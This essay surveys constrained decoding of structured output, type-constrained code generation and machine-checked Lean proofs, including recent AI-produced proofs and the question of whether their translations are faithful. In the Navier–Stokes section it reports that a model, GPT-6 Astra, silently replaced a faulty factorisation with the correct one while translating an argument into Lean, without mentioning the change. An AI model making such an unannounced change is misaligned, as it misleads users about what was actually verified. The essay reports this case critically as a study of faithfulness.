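Koo and colleagues give an example with two possible outputs, `foo(123)` and `bar(456)`. The model gives `foo(123)` a probability of 40% when spelled with tokens that cross grammar boundaries and 20% when spelled with tokens that respect them. It gives `bar(456)` 10% and 30%, respectively. `foo(123)` is therefore more likely overall, with a total of 60% against 40%. If the engine blocks all tokens that cross boundaries, `bar(456)` becomes more likely, because only its 30% and the 20% for `foo(123)` remain.

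Their solution uses a transducer, an automaton that writes output as it reads. It reads tokens and writes their characters, which the character automaton then reads. Combining the two machines gives one automaton that reads tokens directly. A token is possible in a given state if the character automaton can read all of its characters in order, starting from that state. After `{"done":`, the tokens `tr`, `true` and `true,"` all pass, but `true}` fails at its last character.

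With a stack, whether a token is allowed can depend on the nesting depth. In a subtask with an empty list, `]}]` closes that list, the subtask and the list containing the subtask. In the outermost task, `]}` already ends the document, so the final `]` is not allowed.

Vocabularies often exceed 100,000 tokens, so checking each one at every step is slow. According to *XGrammar-2* (2026), the engine XGrammar therefore sorts the tokens for each state in advance into those that are always possible, never possible, or dependent on the context, and only the last group needs checking while the model writes. This preparation takes time, which is a problem when new schemas arrive during a conversation, for example because an agent gets new tools. *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression* (2026) reports that XGrammar-2 compiles grammars only as it needs them, and itself proposes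 grouping tokens that behave identically under a grammar.

### Regular, context-free and neither

The set of all JSON documents is context-free, because objects and arrays can nest to any depth. But Koo and colleagues point out that a non-recursive schema limits the depth of nesting, so the documents that fit it form a regular language.

| Schema feature | Class of language |
|---|---|
| Basic types, lists of permitted values, ordinary text patterns, limits on length or size, multiples of a whole number | regular |
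| "All of", "exactly one of" and "not", applied to schemas that are regular | regular |
| References that lead back to the same schema | context-free |
| A ban on duplicate items or keys, if any text can be an item or key | neither |

A regular language can still need a huge automaton. JSON allows fields in any order, so the automaton has to track which of k required fields have already appeared. This takes about 2ᵏ states, more than a million for 20 fields. A grammar that fixes the order avoids the problem but excludes some valid documents.

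JSON objects without duplicate keys do not form a context-free language, which the pumping lemma shows. According to the lemma, every sufficiently long string in a context-free language contains one or two short pieces that one can delete, or repeat the same number of times, and still have a string in the language. An object with the keys `""`, `"a"`, `"aa"` and so on up to a great length, each with the value 0, has no such pieces. If the pieces consist only of a's, deleting them makes some key equal to a shorter key that is already there. If a piece contains anything else, repeating it several times either breaks the format or repeats a whole key.

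An engine can still enforce the ban by storing all the keys written so far, but the grammar alone cannot. Type rules in programming languages pose a similar problem.

### Documents that are cut off, unsupported or false

Constrained decoding guarantees a valid document if the mask enforces every rule of the schema and the model reaches the end of the document, but either condition can fail.

A model that keeps opening subtasks may reach its token limit before it has closed them. An engine could prevent this by tracking the shortest possible ending and blocking any token that would leave too little room for it. For example, if a task and its subtask are open and both of their lists still need closing, the shortest ending is the four characters `]}]}`. The finished document would be valid, though its content might be incomplete.

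The other condition fails if the engine doesn't support every feature of the schema. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) collected 9,558 schemas, mostly from public software projects, and tested six engines from late 2024. The table shows the percentage of schemas that each engine accepted and the percentage for which it produced a valid document. The medium schemas have 30 to 100 fields and the hard ones 100 to 500.

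| Engine | Function calls, valid | Medium, accepted | Medium, valid | Hard, accepted | Hard, valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 90 | – | 38 | – | 13 |
| Guidance | 96 | 79 | 69 | 60 | 41 |
| llama.cpp | 95 | 77 | 57 | 61 | 39 |
| XGrammar | 93 | 79 | 52 | 69 | 28 |
| Outlines | 95 | 72 | 29 | 47 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 89 | 13 | 12 | 9 | 9 |

The open-source engines ran with a one-billion-parameter model, while OpenAI's ran with the company's own model, so their results are not directly comparable. Gemini, the sixth engine, reached 86% on function calls but supported less than 1% of the medium and hard schemas.

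An engine can accept a schema and still fail. Outlines often exceeded the 40-second limit, while XGrammar more often ignored rules in the schema. In a separate test with 43 categories of schema feature, XGrammar let through at least one invalid document in 38 categories, compared with one category for Guidance. Guidance rejected at least one schema in 25 categories, compared with three for XGrammar. A rejected schema is safer for the user than an ignored rule, because the user can see the rejection.

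Engines often lack support for a schema feature for reasons that have little to do with the class of the language. An automaton can check whether a number is a multiple of 7 by tracking the remainder as it reads the digits, but none of the six engines supported this kind of check. None supported "exactly one of" either, which occurred in 1,437 schemas.

Constrained decoding can also be faster than unconstrained decoding. After `true`, the only possible continuation in the example is `,"sub":[`, so an engine can insert it without running the model. On the medium schemas, Guidance took 7.6 milliseconds per token, compared with 16.7 without constraints, 29.1 for llama.cpp and 46.6 for Outlines. Outlines also took eight seconds to prepare each schema. The system of Koo and colleagues prepared a JSON schema in a few milliseconds where Outlines took tens of seconds, so constrained decoding doesn't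 require slow preparation.

Most of the benchmark's authors work at Microsoft, where Guidance originated, and the results describe software that is two years old. More recently, *STAGE* (2026) used XGrammar on a different set of 851 schemas. XGrammar compiled all but 53, which used special text formats, required numbers to be multiples of a given value, or banned duplicate items.

Even a perfect mask does not make the values true, as with Ada Lovelace's date of birth in the last section. When *STAGE* applied masks to Qwen3-4B, the share of keys outside the schema fell from 4.7% to 0.6%, but the score for correct values also fell, from 69.1 to 66.9.

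### Valid documents with the wrong probabilities

Masking can also distort the model's choice among valid documents. Suppose a field must contain either `"Austria"` or `"Belgium"`, but the model's most likely answer is `"Any"`, which the schema forbids. Without masking, the model starts with A 90% of the time, but only 1% of these answers continue as Austria. It starts with B 10% of the time, and 90% of these answers continue as Belgium. Belgium is therefore ten times as likely as Austria. With masking, the model still starts with A 90% of the time and must then continue as Austria, so it writes Austria in 90% of cases.

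Without a mask, the model writes Austria with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and Belgium with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Austria makes up 0.009/0.099, or about 9%, of its valid answers. With a mask, both first letters are allowed, so the model still writes A 90% of the time. The mask then allows only Austria, so 90% of the answers are Austria.

The correct probability of a next token is proportional to

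(the model's probability of the token) × (the probability that the model, writing freely from there, ends up with a valid document).

*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls the second factor *expected future grammaticality*. Masking replaces it with 1 whenever it is above zero. Computing the factor exactly is generally intractable, for the same reason that the next bit of a satisfying assignment can be hard to compute.

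Park and colleagues demonstrate the distortion with a grammar that accepts 00000 and the sixteen five-bit strings that start with 1. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) calculates that if a model gives all five-bit strings the same probability, 00000 should make up 1/17 of the valid output, but masking raises its share to half. Mixtral-8x7B shows the same effect. When asked for a binary string ending in 1, it complied about 90% of the time without a mask, but only 30% of the time when a mask enforced this grammar.

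*Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule that no word may have more than five letters. A model can follow it easily until it writes "a 30-yr fixed mortg", which has no sensible continuation under the rule. The tokens that the mask still allows then have a very low total probability, which an engine can use as a warning.

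### Ways to correct the probabilities

In **rejection sampling**, the model writes whole documents without a mask, and a checker discards the invalid ones. The valid documents that remain have exactly the right probabilities. If a fraction Z of the documents is valid, getting one takes 1/Z attempts on average, which is about ten in the Austria and Belgium example. Harder formats can take far more. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025), Llama-3.1-8B was asked for test files for a database program, and only 2 of 500 were valid.

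**Grammar-aligned decoding.** Park and colleagues' algorithm starts with ordinary masking and learns from each output how much probability the mask removed. If the first output is Austria, the algorithm records that only 1% of the probability after A was valid and lowers the weight of A from 0.9 to 0.009. B keeps its weight of 0.1, so the next output is Austria with probability 8%. Once Belgium has also appeared, the weight of B falls to 0.09 and the probability of Austria rises to the correct 9%.

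The probabilities approach the exact values as the number of samples grows, but the first output is no better than with plain masking. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues report that the method can take thousands of samples to start converging. On the database files, 100 samples from the method were further from the right distribution than samples from masking.

**Replacing parts of a document.** Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues instead generate one output with the mask, then repeatedly rewrite it from a random position onward, still using the mask. They accept or reject each new version by comparing the model's probabilities, corrected for how often masking proposes each version. The simplest variant always rewrites from the start. It accepts every change from Austria to Belgium, but only one in 90 changes from Belgium to Austria. The probability of Austria falls from 90% to 34% after ten steps and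 17% after twenty. Each step requires another generation, but the process can stop after any step because every intermediate version is valid.

**Sequential Monte Carlo.** This method writes several documents side by side. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, repeat three steps:

1. Extend each document by one token, using the mask.
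2. Multiply the document's weight by the share of probability that the mask left in place.
3. If the weights have become very uneven, replace the documents by random copies, chosen in proportion to their weights.

Suppose nine of ten documents start with A and one with B. After the next token, each of the nine has weight 0.01 and the tenth has weight 0.9. The nine together have 0.09 of the total weight of 0.99, which is the correct 9%. But there is a 35% chance that none of the ten starts with B, in which case the method can only return Austria. More documents reduce this risk but require more computation.

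Correcting the probabilities improves accuracy only modestly. When Loula and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B write database queries, its accuracy was 53.1% without a mask, 55.9% with one and 59.7% with corrected weights. The full method, which also checks whether column names belong to the right tables, reached 62.0%. On a task of stating a planning goal formally, correcting the weights made no significant difference, but checking partial answers in a simulator helped greatly. These checks rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token.

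Some checks, unlike grammars, have no automaton that can quickly produce a mask. Lipkin and colleagues therefore draw a token first and check only that one. If it is invalid, they remove it and draw again, which gives the same probabilities as a full mask, usually after far fewer checks. A second round of draws, in which the rejected tokens stay out, provides the estimate

(1 − r) / (n + 1)

of the share of probability that is valid. Here r is the total probability of the tokens rejected in the first round, and n is the number rejected in both rounds. The estimate is right on average, so sequential Monte Carlo can use it as a weight.

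Another remedy is to train the model with the mask on. *GrammarRL* (2026) does this during reinforcement learning and rewards complete documents, so the model can adapt its early choices to what the grammar allows later.

### Whether a strict format harms reasoning

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) found that strict formats could lower accuracy on reasoning tasks, though they could raise it on classification tasks by limiting the possible answers. Most models did about as well as without any format when they first answered in ordinary language and then converted the answer.

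Will Kurt of dottxt, the company behind Outlines, replied that poor prompts, too little context and badly designed schemas had caused the decline. Geng and colleagues used his prompts to test Llama-3.1-8B on three reasoning tasks. The output was a JSON object with a `reasoning` field followed by an `answer` field. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Engine | Joining the last letters of names | Tracking swaps | School mathematics |
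|---|---|---|---|
| none | 50.7 | 52.6 | 80.1 |
| XGrammar | 51.2 | 52.7 | 83.7 |
| llama.cpp | 52.0 | 52.6 | 82.4 |
| Outlines | 53.3 | 53.0 | 81.6 |
| Guidance | 54.0 | 55.9 | 83.8 |

No engine lowered accuracy, but many of the gains were small. The engines' results also differed, although exact masks for the same rules should give the same results. Details such as how an engine handles spaces or the boundary between prompt and output probably matter. The test let the model reason before it answered, so it doesn't show what happens when the model must answer immediately.

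Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025) analyse that case in *CRANE*. Suppose a model must decide whether a path leads from one point of a directed graph to another, and the grammar allows only the outputs 0 and 1. The model must then answer in a single forward pass, and a transformer with a fixed number of layers and log precision can solve only problems in TC0 that way. The path problem is complete for NL, the class of problems that a nondeterministic machine can solve with logarithmic memory, so no such transformer can solve it for inputs of every length unless TC0 = NL. A transformer can solve it if it may write out a chain of thought first. The TC0 limit applies to every grammar that allows only finitely many outputs.

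The remedy is to extend the grammar to allow reasoning before the answer. The CRANE system does this by letting the model write freely and applying the mask only between two markers that enclose the answer. In one example, the model had to write a formula for the price of hiring a vehicle. It wrote a valid but wrong formula when masked throughout, and reasoned first but wrote an invalid formula when unmasked. With CRANE, it wrote a formula that was both valid and correct. On two benchmarks of mathematical and logical reasoning, CRANE improved accuracy by up to 10 percentage points over the alternatives.

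The theorem concerns ever longer inputs, but the losses that He and colleagues measured on competition problems without written reasoning suggest that an answer-only format can reduce performance on ordinary problems too. The order of the fields matters for the same reason. If `answer` comes before `reasoning`, the model has to answer before it has written any reasoning. Models that reason before they start the document avoid this problem, as long as the mask isn't applied until the document starts.

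A mask can still make an answer wrong after the model has finished reasoning. Geng and colleagues imagine a model that is about to write 89,000 in a field for whole numbers. The mask blocks the comma after 89, so the model has to continue in an unfamiliar way of writing the number and might end up with 890000.

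## Writing programs that must compile and proofs that must check

Most programming languages require a programmer to declare a name before using it. No context-free grammar can express this rule, so a grammar mask like those for JSON cannot enforce it. In the following program, the second name has to repeat the first exactly:

```
let total;
total = 1;
```

Names can have any length. If we take all valid programs of this shape whose names consist of a's and b's, and keep only the two names with a # between them, we get a language of doubled words, such as `abb#abb`. As in Shieber's argument about Swiss German, if the valid programs formed a context-free language, the doubled words would too.

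The pumping lemma rules this out, as it did for JSON objects without duplicate keys. The one or two deletable pieces always lie within a stretch of at most k symbols, for some fixed k. In aᵏbᵏ#aᵏbᵏ, deleting the # breaks the format, and deleting symbols from only one name makes the names differ in length. If one piece lies on each side of the #, the k-symbol limit means that the first contains only b's and the second only a's, so deleting them leaves two different names.

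A pushdown automaton can't check that two names match, because its stack returns the letters of the first name in reverse order. A circuit can compare the names letter by letter in parallel, so the language of doubled words is in AC0, as is aⁿbⁿcⁿ. Compilers keep a table of declared names in addition to the grammar.

### Applying type rules to each token

Compilers also check types, for example that a function that expects text does not receive a number. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, built an engine that enforces such rules while a model writes TypeScript, a typed version of JavaScript. One of their examples breaks off in the middle of an expression:

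```
function is_int(text: string): boolean {
  const num = Number(text);
  return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
```

| Continuation | Allowed by the grammar | Allowed by the type rules | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `;` | no | no | a bracket is still open |
| `ber` | yes | no | the program declares no `number` |
| `()` | yes | no | `num` is not a function |
| `, 10)` | yes | no | `parseInt` expects text first |
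| `.toString()` | yes | yes | it turns the number into text |

Without the type rules, the model CodeLlama 34B wrote `, 10)`, and the program did not compile. With them, it wrote `.toString()`.

The engine has to determine whether an unfinished expression can still become one of the required type, which an ordinary compiler cannot do because it checks only finished programs. To do this, the engine searches a graph whose points are types and whose links are operations. From "number", `.toString` leads to "function that returns text", and calling that function leads to "text", so the engine allows this continuation.

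Mündler and colleagues, like Lipkin and colleagues, check one drawn token at a time instead of the whole vocabulary. With a small model, the first token drawn was valid 99.4% of the time. Checking the whole vocabulary at every step took more than five minutes for every task.

They tested six open models on two sets of short programming tasks. The table shows results for four of the models on the first set, with 636 programs per model.

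| Model | Fail to compile, no type rules | Fail to compile, type rules | Pass the tests, no type rules, % | Pass the tests, type rules, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 103 | 44 | 29.1 | 30.2 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 86 | 28 | 41.0 | 43.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 15 | 2 | 69.5 | 71.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 17 | 2 | 79.6 | 81.8 |

Averaged over the six models, type rules removed 75% of the compile errors on this set and 52% on the other. A perfect grammar mask would have removed only 9% and 5%, because nearly all the errors were type errors. The effect on passing tests was much smaller, since most programs compiled anyway and a program that compiles can still be wrong. CodeLlama had 58 fewer compile errors but only about 15 more passing programs, while Qwen2.5 had 15 fewer compile errors and about 14 more passing programs.

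The engine covers only part of TypeScript, so Mündler and colleagues applied it only to programs that had failed to compile without it. Some of the gain could therefore come from having a second attempt. Generation took 39% longer on the first set and 52% longer on the second. Some errors remained because the model never finished its program after the engine blocked the token it would otherwise have generated.

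### Programs that compile but do the wrong thing

Another of their examples is a function that should return the largest divisor of n below n itself:

```
function largest_divisor(n: number): number {
  for (let i = n - 1; i > 0; i--) {
    if (n % i === 0) return i;
  }
}
```

The compiler rejects it because the loop might end without returning anything. This can't happen for whole numbers from 2 upwards, since every number is divisible by 1, but the type rules don't account for arithmetic. The engine forced the model to add a statement, and the model added `return 1;`, though `return 7;` would also have compiled.

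Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no program can decide, for all programs, whether they do what someone asked for. His theorem covers every property of what a program computes, rather than of its text, that some programs have and others lack. To prove this for the divisor task, we can take any program P and write a program Q that first runs P, ignores the output and then computes the largest divisor correctly. Q does the task if and only if P halts. A program that could judge every attempt at the task could therefore decide whether any given program halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

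The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs. People can still show that a particular program is correct, and a checker that sometimes gives no answer can still be useful.

Tests show that a program gives the right result on the inputs someone tried. A function that always returns 1 passes a test with n = 7, and only a test such as n = 12 reveals the error.

Static analysis examines a program without running it and can rule out one kind of error for all inputs. By Rice's theorem, an analysis that always answers and never accepts a program that can produce such an error at run time must reject some programs that are free of it, as the TypeScript compiler does with the loop above.

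Verification proves that a program meets a written specification for every input. Here, the specification could require that the result be the largest divisor of n that is smaller than n. The user may also want properties the specification omits, such as speed. For a prime near one billion, the loop takes about a billion steps.

A verified program can also behave differently from its mathematical model. The proof might assume exact whole numbers, whereas TypeScript starts rounding them above 2⁵³. To avoid such mismatches, a commenter on *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* recommends writing the program in the proof system's own language from the start.

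### Checking a proof and finding one

As Nesterov (2026) recalls in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, David Hilbert defined a formal proof as a list of statements in which each is either an axiom or a statement B that follows from two earlier statements, A and "A implies B". A program can check such a list line by line without understanding the subject.

Finding a proof is harder than checking one. If a statement has no proof, a search through all strings never ends. Alonzo Church and Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide for every statement whether a proof exists. If the proof is limited to n symbols, the question can be decided, but it is an NP problem, like finding a satisfying assignment.

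Lean is a programming language in which people write formal proofs, and Mathlib is its main library of mathematics. In Lean, a statement is a type and a proof is an expression of that type. Checking a proof is thus a form of type checking, and searching for one resembles the engine's search for a way to turn `num` into text, with far more complicated types. This is a complete theorem with its proof:

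```
theorem double (n : Nat) : n + n = 2 * n := by omega
```

In Lean, `omega` calls a program that looks for proofs about whole numbers. The program constructs a full proof, and the kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, checks every step. If `omega` has a fault, or if a language model picks the wrong method, the kernel rejects the result. Users therefore have to trust the kernel but not whatever wrote the proof.

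Someone also has to check that the proof doesn't assume what it should prove. Lean accepts the placeholder `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and authors can add axioms of their own, but Lean can list both. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes how Claude formalised the theorem in about eleven days in August 2026, with no placeholders and only Lean's three standard axioms. The proof has 13 million lines, but nobody needs to read them to know that the theorem follows from the axioms.

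A bug in the kernel would undermine this. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes how a co-author of a rival checker used a flaw in Lean to "prove" the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. Anyone who read that proof could find the trick, but the post predicts that within a year a false proof of this kind will get past both human and AI reviewers. Running proofs through a second, independently written checker reduces the risk, because a false proof would then have to exploit a flaw in each.

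### What repeated attempts achieve

If a model finds a valid proof with probability p per attempt, and attempts are independent, then k attempts produce at least one with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% for 100 attempts and 99.3% for 500. The failed attempts only waste time, because the kernel rejects them. Without a checker, the correct attempt would be hard to identify, as with the repeated attempts on ChomskyBench.

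Checking parts of a proof helps even more. Suppose a theorem needs 20 intermediate results and the model proves each with probability 1/2. It gets all 20 right in about one of every million attempts at the whole proof. If the kernel checks each result separately, the model needs about 40 attempts at individual results in total.

Repeated attempts can't help if the model has no chance of succeeding, and they make flaws in the checker more dangerous. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a false proof that the checker accepts, a million independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

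*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) gives an idea of what AI systems can achieve with a checker. By 2 October, the best system had produced proofs that the checker accepted for 40 of 50 theorems from the *Annals*, a leading mathematics journal.

### A machine-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP with a version in Lean, and OpenAI released another later that day. Leslie Valiant had posed the question in the 1970s. It concerns two similar formulas for a square table of numbers. For the table with rows a, b and c, d, they are

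determinant = ad − bc,  permanent = ad + bc.

For an n × n table, both add up n! products, but in the permanent every product has a plus sign. Arithmetic circuits of polynomial size can compute the determinant. Anthropic's theorem, as Computational Complexity explains, is that for the permanent such circuits need at least

2^(c (log n)^(4/3))

gates, for some constant c > 0. This grows faster than any polynomial. With c = 1 and base-2 logarithms, it passes n³ when log n reaches 27 and n⁴ when log n reaches 64. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3. The best known circuits need about 2ⁿ gates, so the exact size remains open. Aaronson writes that the Lean versions certify these proofs to a higher standard than journals normally demand.

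These proofs do not contradict the limits on a single forward pass, because a model that works for hours makes many passes. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman reports that the 722 papers OpenAI released in October took an average of three hours of work per result, by the company's own figure. Lean also checks the proofs outside the network. One-pass limits are therefore a poor guide to which theorems such a system can prove.

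The proofs also do not refute the limits on longer computations. Complexity classes describe problems with infinitely many inputs, whereas VP ≠ VNP is a single statement. Church and Turing's theorem still applies, so no system can settle every mathematical statement, no matter how many famous ones it proves.

### Whether the formal statement is the intended one

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) points out that this check does not show whether the statement matches what its author meant.

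*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives an example. Suppose a text defines m as the smallest natural number for which x + y = m has no solution in natural numbers, sets r = 1/(m + 1), and claims that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. No such m exists, because x = m and y = 0 always solve x + y = m, so r is undefined. A common Lean function for the smallest member of a set returns 0 if the set is empty. A translation that uses this function makes m = 0 and r = 1, and the kernel accepts the claim.

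They then replace x + y = m with arbitrary polynomial equations. No program can decide in every case whether m exists, even if it could decide which programs halt. They conclude that faithful translation by AI is harder than the halting problem.

The result about equations is correct, but it doesn't make mistranslation unavoidable. Lean has another function for finding the smallest number with a given property, and this one requires a proof that such a number exists. A translator that uses this function can't complete the definition when m doesn't exist. The translator may have to leave some texts untranslated, but a human translator would have the same problem.

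The main case Bastounis and colleagues examine is OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. OpenAI announced it in September 2026 with a written paper and a Lean version, and Bastounis and colleagues found that the two differ. To control m derivatives of a certain function, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of another function, while the closest Lean result uses m + 5. In a later step, the Lean version proves a different bound on the pressure by a different argument.

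Such differences can arise because the usual procedure accepts any valid proof of the final theorem. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. It factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When asked to translate the argument into Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change. The kernel accepted the new proof, but this is no evidence that the original argument was sound.

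Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code proves the Navier–Stokes theorem, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. They object that the Lean version doesn't certify the written argument. A mathematician who wants to reuse the estimate with m + 4 derivatives still has to check it by hand. The difference doesn't affect the theorem, because the kernel has confirmed that the weaker estimate is enough to prove it.

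Aaronson doesn't name this paper, but he dismisses attempts to declare a proof fallacious on the grounds that its Lean version deviates slightly from the text. Bill Gasarch names the paper in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (Computational Complexity, 2026) and agrees that the risk is encoding theorems wrongly rather than bugs in Lean. He notes Lean's good track record but says mathematics is in "uncharted territory", and he expects people to read the proofs over time and repair them if necessary.

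The part of a machine-checked proof that people have to read can be small. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) measured the Lean files for a set of results that OpenAI released in August. The theorem statements and their definitions made up 0.263% of the material, or about 57 kilobytes. The statements relied on 218 definitions written for the purpose, and a mistake in one of them could change what a theorem means. According to OpenAI's records, no human expert in the field had checked this part.

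Others object that a checked proof may teach people little, even if the theorem is true. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, argue that a theorem becomes part of mathematics only when people have read, criticised and absorbed it. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, provides some evidence that AI-written proofs are poorly organised, which affects how much people can learn from them. Of the OpenAI proofs he measured, 40% would be shorter without their intermediate claims, compared with 13% of those in Mathlib.

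### How often translations go wrong

Errors are common even in careful work by people. People translated and reviewed the 50 statements in the dataset from the *Annals of Mathematics* by hand, but AI models later audited them and found mistakes in 11. In seven other cases, the audit found that the published theorem itself was false without a missing assumption, usually a trivial one. The same paper reports that a public collection of 3,604 formal statements had received 511 corrections for mistranslation by October 2026.

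Automatic translation can do much worse. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. Bastounis and colleagues quote a Lean user, Jack McCarthy, who examined one book in which Meta counted 56% of the target statements as formalised. He couldn't find a formalised statement without a fatal error. Meta had relied mainly on other AI models to check whether the translations were faithful.

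Mistranslation can also make a correct argument look wrong. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean and reports errors. Of 56 proofs that experts judged fully correct, the system marked 11 as containing an error and 4 as incomplete.

Results were better for *KAPPA* (2026), a system that checks proofs in statistics papers and also reviews whether each formal statement matches the paper. On four papers with answers prepared in advance, 17 of 19 verdicts were acceptable, and one of the other two was better than the prepared answer. It also found the known errors in three published papers. Seven papers are too few to estimate an error rate, as *KAPPA* acknowledges.

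These figures measure different things, so they don't give a single error rate for translation, but they show that a person or a separate audit should check the statement even after the kernel accepts the proof. One useful test is to derive known special cases from the formal statement. Another is to show that its assumptions can all hold at once, because a theorem with contradictory assumptions is true but useless.

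### Are some tasks too complex to perform or verify?

In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) argue that language models and agents cannot perform or verify tasks above a certain complexity. A model that reads N tokens, each as a vector of d numbers, does about N²d operations to produce the next token. They conclude that if a prompt contains a task of complexity n³ or higher, with n smaller than N, the model will unavoidably hallucinate.

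The figure N²d covers only one token. With polynomially many tokens, a model can solve every problem in P, including those that take n³ steps. Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning tokens help, because each pass still has the same limit and the number of tokens is too small for many complex tasks. The first reason fails because a model can simulate a Turing machine, each step of which fits into one pass. The second is a real constraint. One of their examples is listing all strings of length k over two symbols, and for k = 40 there are about a trillion. But any computer would need about a trillion steps to list them.

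Their example of matrix multiplication doesn't exceed even the limit for one token. The ordinary method takes about n³ steps for two n × n matrices, but the prompt has to contain all 2n² entries, so N is at least 2n² and N² is at least 4n⁴. For n = 100, the multiplication takes about one million steps, while N² is at least 400 million.

The proof relies on the time hierarchy theorem, which guarantees that some problems need more time than a given limit allows, but the proof does not show that any particular task is one of them. The hard problems come from a diagonal argument, and *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* warns that the practical meaning of such arguments needs careful discussion.

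Sikka and Sikka's verification example is confirming that a route through 20 cities is the shortest possible. Comparing it with every other route would require about 6 × 10¹⁶ checks. They exclude shortcuts, but a standard algorithm from 1962 needs only about 20² × 2²⁰, or 420 million, steps, which an agent can run on an ordinary computer. The number of steps still grows exponentially with the number of cities, so the problem remains hard for large maps. Other claims are much easier to check. Confirming that the route is shorter than 1,000 kilometres takes 20 additions, and the work of checking a Lean proof depends on the proof itself, however long it took to find.

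An agent that runs Lean or another program is also not limited to what its network can compute, so Sikka and Sikka's theorem, which explicitly includes agents, is wrong for agents with tools. They do accept that several models working together can do more than one, and they mention systems that combine models with other methods. Their warning still applies to a model that must answer at once, without written reasoning or tools, and to a second model that checks the first one's answer in the same way.
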